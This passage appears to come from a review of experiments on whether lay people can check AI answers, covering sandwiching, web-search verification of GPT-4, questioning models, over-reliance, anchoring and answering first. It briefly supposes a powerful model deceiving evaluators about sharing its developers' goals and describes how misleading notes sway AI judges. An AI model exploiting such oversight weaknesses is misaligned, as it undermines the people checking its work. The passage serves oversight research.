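People in the control group, who had no guidance, each spent around 16 hours on research and answered an average of 74 per cent of the 48 questions correctly. The guidance group averaged 73 per cent. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75 per cent. The control group's average was about half a question below that baseline, so people in it rejected slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

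Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people to do Anna's task with web search and no AI answer. These ten averaged 73 per cent. The group was too small to show whether searching and checking are equally accurate, since its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 82 per cent. The researchers also added this group outside their preregistered plan and didn't assign people to it at random.

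Two of the ten searchers scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent, lower than nearly all of them. The standard deviation was 12 points among the searchers and only 4 in the control group. People who mostly follow the same advice will get similar scores, which here would cluster around 75 per cent. Seeing the answer may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, though ten people are too few to be sure.

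The guidance didn't help, perhaps because much of it was poor. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, an expert judged which of its six suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Only 39 per cent of the suggestions met that standard, including 10 out of 18 for surgery but 4 out of 18 for Lojban. Even among those GPT-4 had labelled high priority, the average was 55 per cent, perhaps because the model that wrote the suggestions had also got the questions wrong.

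The guidance may have done some harm. Among the first 67 participants, the guidance group scored 72 per cent and the control group 74, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who had somewhat different instructions and a bonus of $15 for each right answer. Over the whole experiment, people with guidance moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as the control group did, but moved slightly less towards its right ones.

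### Confidence rose even when the answer was wrong

Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0. The control group's final log-odds on the correct answer averaged 1.31, which is equivalent to odds of 3.7 to 1 (*e*^1.31), or a probability of 79 per cent. The group was at about 54 per cent before seeing GPT-4's answer, so they began with almost no idea and ended fairly confident in the right option.

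Much of that gain came during the research, which roughly doubled the odds the control group assigned to the correct answer. This does not necessarily mean the research worked. GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, so someone who simply became surer of its answer would also show a gain.

Research helped people somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose in both cases, but it rose less when the answer was wrong. In the control group, the difference was 0.72 in log-odds, which means that the odds people gave to GPT-4's answer were multiplied by about twice as large a factor when it was right.

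The published averages allow a rough estimate of how people's confidence in GPT-4's answers changed. If they started at 50 per cent, and reading an answer persuaded them equally whether it was right or wrong, their confidence would have been about 69 per cent after reading it. Research would then have raised this to about 88 per cent for right answers and 78 per cent for wrong ones. The exact figures depend on those two assumptions, but they suggest that the research did little to expose GPT-4's mistakes.

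### Taking silence as support

Participants also wrote short summaries of their reasoning, and they often reported becoming more confident in GPT-4's answer when research turned up nothing against it. One participant, who was wrongly persuaded on an evidence-law question, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another followed all the suggested research on a medical condition, found nothing that disputed the answer, and concluded that it must be right.

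Finding no errors in an answer is some evidence that it is right, but how much depends on how likely the search was to find an error if there was one. If Ben misses four errors in five, finding none should raise his confidence only from 75 per cent to 79 per cent. If he believes he would have caught half of them, his confidence will rise to 86 per cent.

Some searches are also better at confirming an answer than at finding errors in it. One participant researched each point in the guidance, reasoning that a mismatch with the search results could mean GPT-4's answer was wrong, and found that everything matched. This makes sense if a wrong answer usually contains several false statements, but the rationale for B in the printing-press case contains only one, so Ben could confirm everything else in it and still be wrong.

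The instructions may have encouraged this in the first group, whose participants had to use any leftover time to verify specific claims in GPT-4's answer. The researchers dropped that rule for the second group and paid its participants for accuracy, but they also became more confident in wrong answers after research.

A person whose search finds nothing useful could also remain undecided, but other evidence suggests that AI advice discourages this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated their willingness to decline, although the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with access answered more questions than people without it but were right only about a third as often. Paying people for accuracy helped, but did not fully restore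 their caution.

### How much of the rise was bias?

Recchia and colleagues interpret their result as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes or to give it more weight. The belief here was that GPT-4 was probably right. But that belief was true, so some of the rise in confidence was reasonable.

If a source is right three times in four, someone with no opinion who learns its answer should become 75 per cent confident in that answer. This is true even when the answer is wrong, because the person can't yet tell that it is. Bias isn't needed to explain a rise in confidence from 50 to 75 per cent.

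The rise during research is different. Suppose a checker is 75 per cent confident that an answer is right before searching, and that a search turns up an apparent contradiction for 40 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. Confidence should fall to 27 per cent if the checker finds a contradiction and rise to 83 per cent if not. Average confidence in the wrong answers will therefore fall from 75 per cent to about 60 per cent.

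The direction of this result doesn't depend on the numbers. A person who correctly judges how informative a search is may become more confident in a particular wrong answer, but over many wrong answers, their average log-odds for those answers will fall or stay the same. In the experiment, the average rose, for which there are at least four possible reasons, and only one is confirmation bias in the strict sense.

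People may have been slow to trust GPT-4. If their confidence was 69 per cent after reading its answer, they trusted it less than it deserved, and they may have corrected for this later. On the rough estimate above, their final confidence in wrong answers was 78 per cent, only slightly above the 75 per cent that trust alone would justify. Almost all of the rise since the start could then be reasonable trust that came late. Even so, 20 minutes of research should have brought confidence in the wrong answers below 75 per cent, and it apparently didn't.

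The evidence online may also have been misleading. Anna could misapply the postal rule and become confident in B without having seen that answer. If searchers without an AI answer also moved towards GPT-4's wrong options, the supplied answer didn't cause the shift. With only 12 wrong answers in the experiment, a few misleading questions could have a large effect.

Another possibility is that participants overestimated how good their searches were at finding errors, as Ben does if he thinks he would catch half of them. Someone with no preference for either option could misjudge their own ability in this way.

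Finally, people may have shown confirmation bias by searching for support, or by counting agreement as strong evidence while explaining away anything that didn't fit. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. The participants' written summaries are consistent with this explanation, but also with people overestimating their own searching. At least one participant simply deferred to GPT-4, writing that they couldn't reach a conclusion from the research and leaned towards GPT-4 because it was usually right.

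The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary web research often fails to correct misplaced trust, but far weaker evidence about how much of that failure is due to confirmation bias.

### Experiments that could separate bias from trust

The simplest improvement would be to tell participants the exact accuracy rate and let them practise until their confidence after reading an answer averages about 75 per cent. If their confidence in wrong answers later rose, the cause could no longer be that they were slow to trust the supplied answers. A group of searchers who never see the answer, but who move the same slider before and after their research, would show how much of the rise comes from misleading pages.

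A researcher could also vary when people see the answer. One group would read it before searching and another afterwards, and both would then give a final judgment. The groups would have the same reason to trust GPT-4, so if the people who saw the answer first were more confident in its mistakes, trust alone couldn't explain why. To find out whether the answer had changed what people looked for or how they judged what they found, the researcher could show their recorded searches to new participants who hadn't seen it. If the new participants found the pages equally convincing, the search had been one-sided, and if they didn't, the original searchers had read too much into the pages.

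Another approach is to supply an opinion that is worthless as evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, did this with AI judges that used software tools to check whether another AI system had completed a task. The researchers added a false note, attributed to an authority, that had no bearing on the correct verdict. The note overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judges had collected decisive evidence. Reasonable trust doesn't explain this well, because a judge with decisive evidence doesn't need anyone's opinion. The equivalent for people would be Michael and colleagues' consultancy, with a judge who knows that a coin toss chose the adviser's side.

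*What's the Difference?* (2026) tried to separate bias from deference in an experiment on self-diagnosis with a voice assistant. Participants' confidence rose when the AI agreed with them but barely fell when it disagreed. They also changed their answers far more often after disagreement. Deference could explain the changed answers, but the paper attributes the uneven change in confidence to confirmation bias. The test isn't conclusive, because someone who switches to the AI's answer may be as sure of the new answer as of the old one. The experiment also concerns people's attachment to their own diagnosis, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants mostly began with no opinion.

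### Other questions and newer models

No direct replication of Recchia and colleagues' experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. In the nearest parallel, Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers. On questions where the model was relatively unsure, people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The researchers found no comparable sign of over-reliance when people instead answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers. This suggests that seeing the answer matters, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

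The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023. People would have better reason to trust a newer model, so they would probably be less likely to catch its mistakes by searching. The two-option format may also have made checking easier than usual, because a participant who doubted answer A could research answer B. Someone checking a chatbot's advice about a lease has no second answer to look up.

Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple kinds of help. A list of research questions gives the checker more work but no opponent who points out the flaw. In a preliminary experiment without web research, they also let people question a model directly, but overall these people were no more accurate than the model itself. Debate may work better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that it improved on consultancy in code, logic and mathematics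 if the judge was capable enough. Their judges were AI models, so the result doesn't show whether lay people are capable enough.

Hiding the supplied answer may not remove the problem either. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators can often guess what a model would say, and may lean towards that guess. Their example is an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' goals. The evaluator already knows what the model claims, has seen it be right about many other things, and may work for an organisation that wants the claim to be true.

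## Letting lay checkers question the model

In most of the experiments described so far, people who saw an AI's answer could accept or reject it but not ask about it. If Ben could question the supplier of answer B, he might ask whether the postal rule covers letters that withdraw an offer, and learn the fact his search missed. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues let people question a model freely in the first experimental test of sandwiching.

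### Exam questions and five-minute stories

The participants answered four-option questions from two collections. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find information for them.

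The model was an Anthropic chatbot, weak by current standards. It had the text of each QuALITY story, but on MMLU it received only what the participant typed. Participants could question it however they liked. They could also reset the conversation, which removed the earlier messages from the model's context but left them on the participant's screen.

Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 from memory or their own reading, without web search. The researchers then left out the best person on each task, because sandwiching needs people who know less than the model and these two had scored 84 and 89 per cent alone, well above the model. The table gives the results for the other eight.

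| | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model at its best, and much higher than they did alone. Bowman and colleagues called this an encouraging sign that researchers can use existing models to study the oversight of stronger systems, but they did not conclude that chatting would be good enough to supervise those systems. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, and they were overconfident. When the combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, the answer was right only 81 per cent of the time.

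The study doesn't show whether Ben would do better than Anna, because the people working alone had no search engine. It also left out the two strongest participants, whom the model was least likely to help. Everyone learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning worked. That isn't possible when the answers are unknown, although participants' accuracy with the model improved by less than a point on average between the first and second halves of the work.

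### Answering what one knows

Participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped them. But Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, people sent the model an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on questions they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

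Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. As a rough calculation, someone who scores 57 per cent on four-option questions might know 43 answers out of 100 and guess the other 57, getting about 14 right. If they take the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57 per cent of those questions, they get about 33 right. That brings their total to 76, almost exactly what participants scored with the model. This strategy could therefore account for the whole gain even if no one evaluated an argument.

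This doesn't show that participants worked this way. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the message counts could look the same even if questioning helped. The calculation also assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the ones they do.

On QuALITY, conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues think the strategy would have been little use there because nobody had time to read the story. The same calculation gives 72 per cent for QuALITY. Participants scored 77 per cent, so they probably did more than defer. One participant's most reliable method was to ask the model for a quotation that contained the answer. Anyone can search the story for the quotation without having to trust the model. The passage may not answer the question,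 but the reader can judge that without special training.

The strategy loses its advantage over deferring once the model correctly answers every question the person knows. Even before then, it leaves many errors uncaught. In the MMLU calculation, the person corrects all 18 of the model's mistakes on the questions they know but accepts all of its roughly 24 mistakes on the rest.

### Questions that few people could answer from memory

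Before their web research experiment, Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary one to test whether questioning helps people who know very little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants gave an answer, questioned a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and answered again. They spent about seven minutes on each question and could not use outside sources. The instructions taught them the methods that Bowman's participants had found useful.

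Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before questioning it. The researchers had asked the model every question in advance, and they chose each person's four questions so that the model's guess was right on exactly three.

Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before questioning the model. Afterwards, those who had not read the arguments scored 69 per cent and those who had read them scored 73 per cent. The model alone scored 75 per cent, which was significantly better than the first group but not significantly better than the second. The two groups' gains from questioning did not differ significantly. But an exploratory analysis found that people who read both arguments were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong, much like people who saw opposing explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment.

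Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had guessed wrong. The published averages imply that they also gave the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it had guessed right. They therefore agreed with about 82 per cent of its right guesses and 63 per cent of its wrong ones. This gap of about 20 points is close to the 22-point gap for people who read a fixed AI answer in the experiments by Si and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. The questions and models differed, but there is no sign that questioning the model made people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

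Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to find out what had gone right. In 20 of them, the model supported the correct answer this time, perhaps because the participant worded the question differently. Another 12 had explanations such as luck, prior knowledge or a participant apparently choosing the opposite answer by mistake. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer by asking in several ways, or did both. Skilful questioning therefore seems to have overcome about one wrong guess in five.

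Ben could use contradictions in the same way. Suppose he asks the model when a withdrawal takes effect, and the reply is that it takes effect when the letter arrives. He then asks whether the seller withdrew in time, and the reply is yes, because the seller posted the withdrawal before the buyer posted the acceptance. Ben doesn't need to know any contract law to see that these replies conflict. He may not know which one to believe, but he has a good reason to stop relying on the answer and a specific point to look up.

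Recchia and colleagues warn that questioning a model won't work if its false beliefs are consistent or if it is good at deceiving people. The contradictions came from GPT-3.5, and Zhou and colleagues found, using AI checkers, that stronger models tend to reason consistently from an early mistake.

The experiment also tested whether good questioning could be taught to a model. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. They promised participants a bonus if this raised its accuracy from 75 per cent to at least 85 per cent. Nobody earned it, though one participant reached 84.9 per cent. That person had held unusually long conversations, and Recchia and colleagues think these worked mainly by giving the model more chances to reconsider its answer.

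### When the model is much better than the person

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides a larger comparison on 396 MMLU questions. In the main study, 650 people recruited online answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, without using any other tools. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when people could consult it immediately.

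| Subject | People alone | People with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| High-school mathematics | 41% | 70% | 85% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 52% | 73% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 84% | 97% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 72% |

GPT-4o helped people a great deal in mathematics and physics, but they would have scored higher by pasting in the question and accepting its answer. On the moral scenarios, people and GPT-4o scored about the same alone. People using GPT-4o scored higher than either, though the difference could be due to chance. People using Llama scored about the same as Llama alone in mathematics. In physics they scored 67 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for Llama alone, but that difference could also be due to chance.

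Most of the loss did not come from people rejecting good answers. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person finished with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had got right in all 50 of its solo attempts. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36 per cent of them. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a related but different question or left out information that the problem needed. (The researchers had another copy of GPT-4o classify the conversations, so these shares are approximate.)

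A fixed answer avoids this problem, because someone has already given the model the whole question. If Ben had to describe the printing-press case himself, he might leave out the date the withdrawal arrived, since he doesn't know it matters. Anyone who lets checkers chat with a model should probably give the model the full question first. Chang and colleagues deliberately prevented people from copying the question, because they wanted to study how people ask questions in their own words.

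People's prompts seem to have sometimes helped the model answer correctly. When people correctly answered questions that GPT-4o almost always got wrong alone, they had gotten the answer from the model about half the time.

The study also shows that a weak baseline can easily make people look like good checkers. With GPT-4o's help, people scored 70 per cent on the high-school mathematics questions. That was 15 points below the model's own score of 85 per cent when it could write out its reasoning, but 19 points above the 51 per cent it scored when it had to reply with a single letter. Bowman's direct score for the model also came from a single letter, so the 66 and 67 per cent from its best method are fairer comparisons.

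### Reviews of many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

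Decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, showed a loss of 0.27 compared with the better of the two. Accepting or rejecting a supplied answer is a decision task. Creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, showed a gain of 0.19, but this was based on only 34 results and could have been chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

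Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design for several tasks and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People classified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with help, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

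ChatBench fits this pattern well. Bowman's QuALITY result doesn't, since the model was better than the people but the combination beat both by a wide margin. That gain may have come from checking quotations, from learning the right answers, or from both. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the experiments in the 2024 review and found that few told participants the right answers as they went along. Among experiments that gave people AI explanations, those with this feedback averaged a gain of 0.30 over the better of the human or the AI alone, and those without it averaged a loss of 0.31. This evidence is correlational, because none of the experiments varied the feedback itself, and the estimate with feedback was too imprecise to rule out no gain.

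The 2024 review mostly covers older AI that made predictions and could not hold a conversation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore reviewed experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the reviewing, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work, so the exact figures need independent confirmation.

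### What questioning adds to a fixed rationale

A fixed rationale contains only what its author chose to include. The rationale for B omits the different rule for withdrawals, but Ben has a chance to ask about it if he can question the model. He can also ask about the law before he learns the model's answer. Bowman's participants found it useful to collect facts and definitions first, and one wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Others asked about each option separately, resetting the conversation between options, to see whether the model's replies were consistent.

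Questioning the model doesn't give Ben an independent source, though. If the model has learned that the postal rule covers withdrawals, it will probably repeat that however he asks. He also has to think of asking about withdrawals, which he failed to do when he searched the web. His own mistakes can affect the replies too. Bowman's participants noticed that the model usually accepted their corrections, which helped when they were right but sometimes led it to accept their misunderstandings.

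There is little direct evidence on whether people judge better when they can ask questions. Recchia and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues, in 2024 experiments, found little difference between advisers the judge could question and advisers who gave a fixed argument. Recchia's own two experiments can't settle this, because they differed in too many ways besides whether people could question the model.

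For a checker who also has a search engine, the most useful questions are probably those whose answers they can look up. Ben could ask the model which case decided when a posted withdrawal takes effect. If it cites *Byrne v Van Tienhoven* (1880), he can look it up and read that a withdrawal has no effect until it arrives. If it cites a case that doesn't exist or concerns only acceptances, he has a reason to doubt answer B that doesn't depend on trusting the model.

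## Deciding whether checkers answer first

Some of Bowman's participants collected facts before asking the model for its answer, so that the answer couldn't influence them. A researcher can require this order. Ben would read the printing-press question, search, and record A or B along with his confidence. He would then see answer B and its rationale, and could keep or change his own answer. He would therefore do Anna's task before his own. Alternatively, the researcher can show him the supplied answer at once, as in ordinary chatbot use.

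### Why a supplied answer pulls

Tversky and Kahneman described *anchoring* in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, distinguish two errors that result from it: adopting a wrong suggestion without examining it, and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. Ben would make the first error if he accepted B because a capable system had produced it, without looking anything up.

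Ben may also have good reason to accept B if he knows that the supplier is usually right and that he himself has no legal training.

These three causes can all lead to the same verdict, so the usual measures don't separate them. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In about 7 per cent of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The researchers call this automation bias, but an expert who sensibly trusted a usually accurate system would produce the same result. So would an expert whose estimates vary from day to day, and no group repeated the task without the AI to measure that variation.

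To separate anchoring from sensible deference, a researcher can again choose the supplied answer by coin toss and tell Ben so, but this time leave out the rationale. Ben then has no reason to defer to the answer and no argument to consider, so any remaining shift toward it is anchoring.

Automation bias shows up in what people look at. Suppose Ben skips a page that Anna opens, and that page would have exposed the mistake. Skipping it could still be sensible if the supplier is nearly always right. But if the researcher tells Ben that the supplier is right only 55 per cent of the time and he still doesn't look, the supplier's track record can't justify his trust.

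Answering first should weaken anchoring and automation bias, because people search before they see the supplied answer. It shouldn't stop them from deferring to that answer when they have good reason to.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

Psychologists study this in *judge-adviser experiments*. A person, the judge, makes an estimate, receives an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The *weight of advice* is the distance the judge moved towards the advice, divided by the initial distance from it:

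weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a judge estimates that 40 per cent of patients recover from an operation within a month. The adviser says 80 per cent, and the judge settles on 70. The judge moved 30 points out of the 40 separating the initial estimate from the advice, so the weight is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. If the judge's initial estimate already equals the advice, the weight is undefined.

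When judge and adviser are about equally good and make independent mistakes, the best weight is 0.5. If the true figure in the example is 65 per cent, the judge started 25 points too low and the adviser was 15 points too high, but their average, 60, is only 5 points off. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, which would take the judge to 52. Yaniv and Kleinberger called this *egocentric discounting* in 2000, and suggested that it happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not all of the adviser's reasons.

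A judge can give advice a high weight without being biased. If the judge's errors are typically twice as large as the adviser's, and the errors are independent and average zero, the best weight for the advice is 0.8, because squaring the errors gives a ratio of 4 to 1 and 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. The judge who moved from 40 to 70 would then have trusted the adviser slightly too little. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54, and read this as moderate anchoring. Without knowing how accurate the doctors and the AI were, we can't tell whether 0.54 was too high or too low.

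Ben's answer is a choice between two options, so he can't move partway. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a measure that suits such questions, the share of cases in which people change their initial answer to match the AI's. A researcher should calculate this share separately for right and wrong advice.

### Underweighting and over-reliance

The findings that people underweight advice and that they over-rely on AI answers mostly come from different situations. In the judge-adviser experiments that found underweighting, people had already formed a view before they received advice. In several of the experiments where people followed wrong AI answers, they saw the AI's answer before committing to their own, and on expert-level questions they may have had no view at all.

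The findings also rest on different measures. The weight of advice averages over good and bad advice, while over-reliance concerns only bad advice. The same people can therefore give advice too little weight and also over-rely on it. In the datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues reanalysed, people followed too little of the AI's good advice and still followed some of the bad.

People's response to advice also depends on how far it is from their own view, though not always in the same direction. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people often discounted advice that was far from their initial judgment, but also a study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates despite strong disagreement.

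Answering first doesn't protect checkers who make the same mistake as the supplier. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 28 pathology experts who gave wrong AI estimates more weight when the estimates matched their own initial errors. If Ben misapplies the postal rule and chooses B, then sees that the supplier also chose B, he will probably become more confident in B.

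### Tests of the two orders

A procedure can make people follow wrong advice less often by making them follow all advice less often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the way an AI's advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to choose for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The researchers analysed these three designs as one group, and found no significant differences when they compared the three with one another.

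When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 per cent of the time and chose correctly 8 per cent of the time. With the three slower designs, people followed it 48 per cent of the time and chose correctly 27 per cent of the time. People with no AI chose correctly on 49 per cent of the same questions, so the slower designs removed only part of the harm. These results combine all three slower designs, so we can't credit the improvement to answering first, and a 30-second wait may have worked just as well.

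Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same, at 56 per cent for people who saw the AI's suggestion at once and 57 per cent for people using the slower designs. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72 per cent of the time with the immediate suggestion and about 67 per cent with the slower designs. That 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, the slower designs improve accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 80 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, they would lower accuracy by about 4 points.

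Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) compared the two orders directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They gave lay people logic puzzles that involved prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens according to a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. A second-best choice earned half marks.

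In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible signs of disease. Eleven saw an AI's verdicts from the start, and eight made provisional diagnoses before seeing them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a system based on GPT-4 before or after giving their own assessment of a patient's case.

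| Study | Measure | Answer shown at once | Person answers first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swaroop and colleagues, with timers | Average score | 72% | 75% |
| | Gave the AI's wrong or second-best answer | 56% | 42% |
| | Time per puzzle | 39 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| | Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
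| Everett and colleagues | Average score | 85% | 82% |
| | Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

(Fogliato and colleagues' accuracy figures cover only the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most.)

The figures for Swaroop and colleagues come from their first experiment, in which everyone alternated between working with and without timers. In their second, 316 people each worked either with or without timers. With timers, people who saw the AI's recommendation immediately were again faster and followed more bad recommendations than those who answered first, and accuracy was again similar. Without timers, the order made no significant difference to accuracy, time or over-reliance. Answering first may therefore help most when people would otherwise rush.

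The radiologists' results include unusually good evidence that they deferred to the AI more than was sensible. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and marked it with a red triangle if the score was at least 60 per cent. Scores of 59 and 61 per cent are nearly equal evidence and should be treated almost alike. Radiologists who saw the AI's verdicts at once reported 20 per cent of the findings that scored just under 60 and 48 per cent of those that scored just over. For radiologists who answered first, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. They made nearly all their diagnoses before seeing any triangles, so their 15-point rise probably reflects real differences between the findings. The rise was 13 points larger among those who saw the verdicts at once, most likely because of the triangle.

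Avoiding this pull by answering first made little difference to the radiologists' overall accuracy. Those who answered first were 90 per cent accurate, compared with 91 per cent for those who saw the AI's verdicts at once. The AI alone was 94 per cent accurate, so following it was usually right.

The doctors were in a similar position, because the AI alone scored higher than they did with conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference. When the supplier is better than the checker, encouraging independence can lower the score.

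Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could anchor on the doctor's answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had not seen the doctor's answers. A researcher who wants a second opinion should therefore generate the supplied answer before the checker starts, or at least keep the checker's answer out of the prompt.

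### What answering first costs

In these experiments, answering first added 17 seconds to a puzzle, about a minute to a medical case, and nothing to an X-ray. It would add more time to expert-level questions that need a search. If Anna needs 30 minutes to reach an answer, Ben will need those 30 minutes plus the time to read and check the rationale. The supplied answer then loses its main advantage, which is saving time.

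A researcher can keep the total time fixed and have checkers do some of their searching before they see the answer, but each stage may then be too short. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read seven documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's settlement offer. Some could use GPT-4o from the start, while others began without it, some of whom never got it. With ten minutes, people who had it from the start wrote better essays. With 30 minutes, those who began without it tended to do better, and those who never had it remembered more of the documents than those who had it from the start. Checking an answer is a different task, but ten minutes alone may also be unproductive for a checker who needs most of that time to understand the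 question.

People may also defend a poor first answer. The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, equivalent to about 5 per cent of those that initially disagreed with the AI.

Confidence in the first answer makes this worse. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which someone's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone with an even chance of switching at three points would switch about 37 per cent of the time at four and 25 per cent at five. The analysis controlled for whether the first answer was right, so the effect isn't merely due to confident people being right more often. However, it covers only 27 people, and the researchers planned it only after the experiment.

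Answering first does little to protect people from a supplied answer's mistakes unless they have had a real chance to work on the question beforehand. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study recorded a first judgment before they saw GPT-4's answer, but they had done no research, so it was close to a guess, and they still came to trust many of GPT-4's mistakes.

### When to require a first answer

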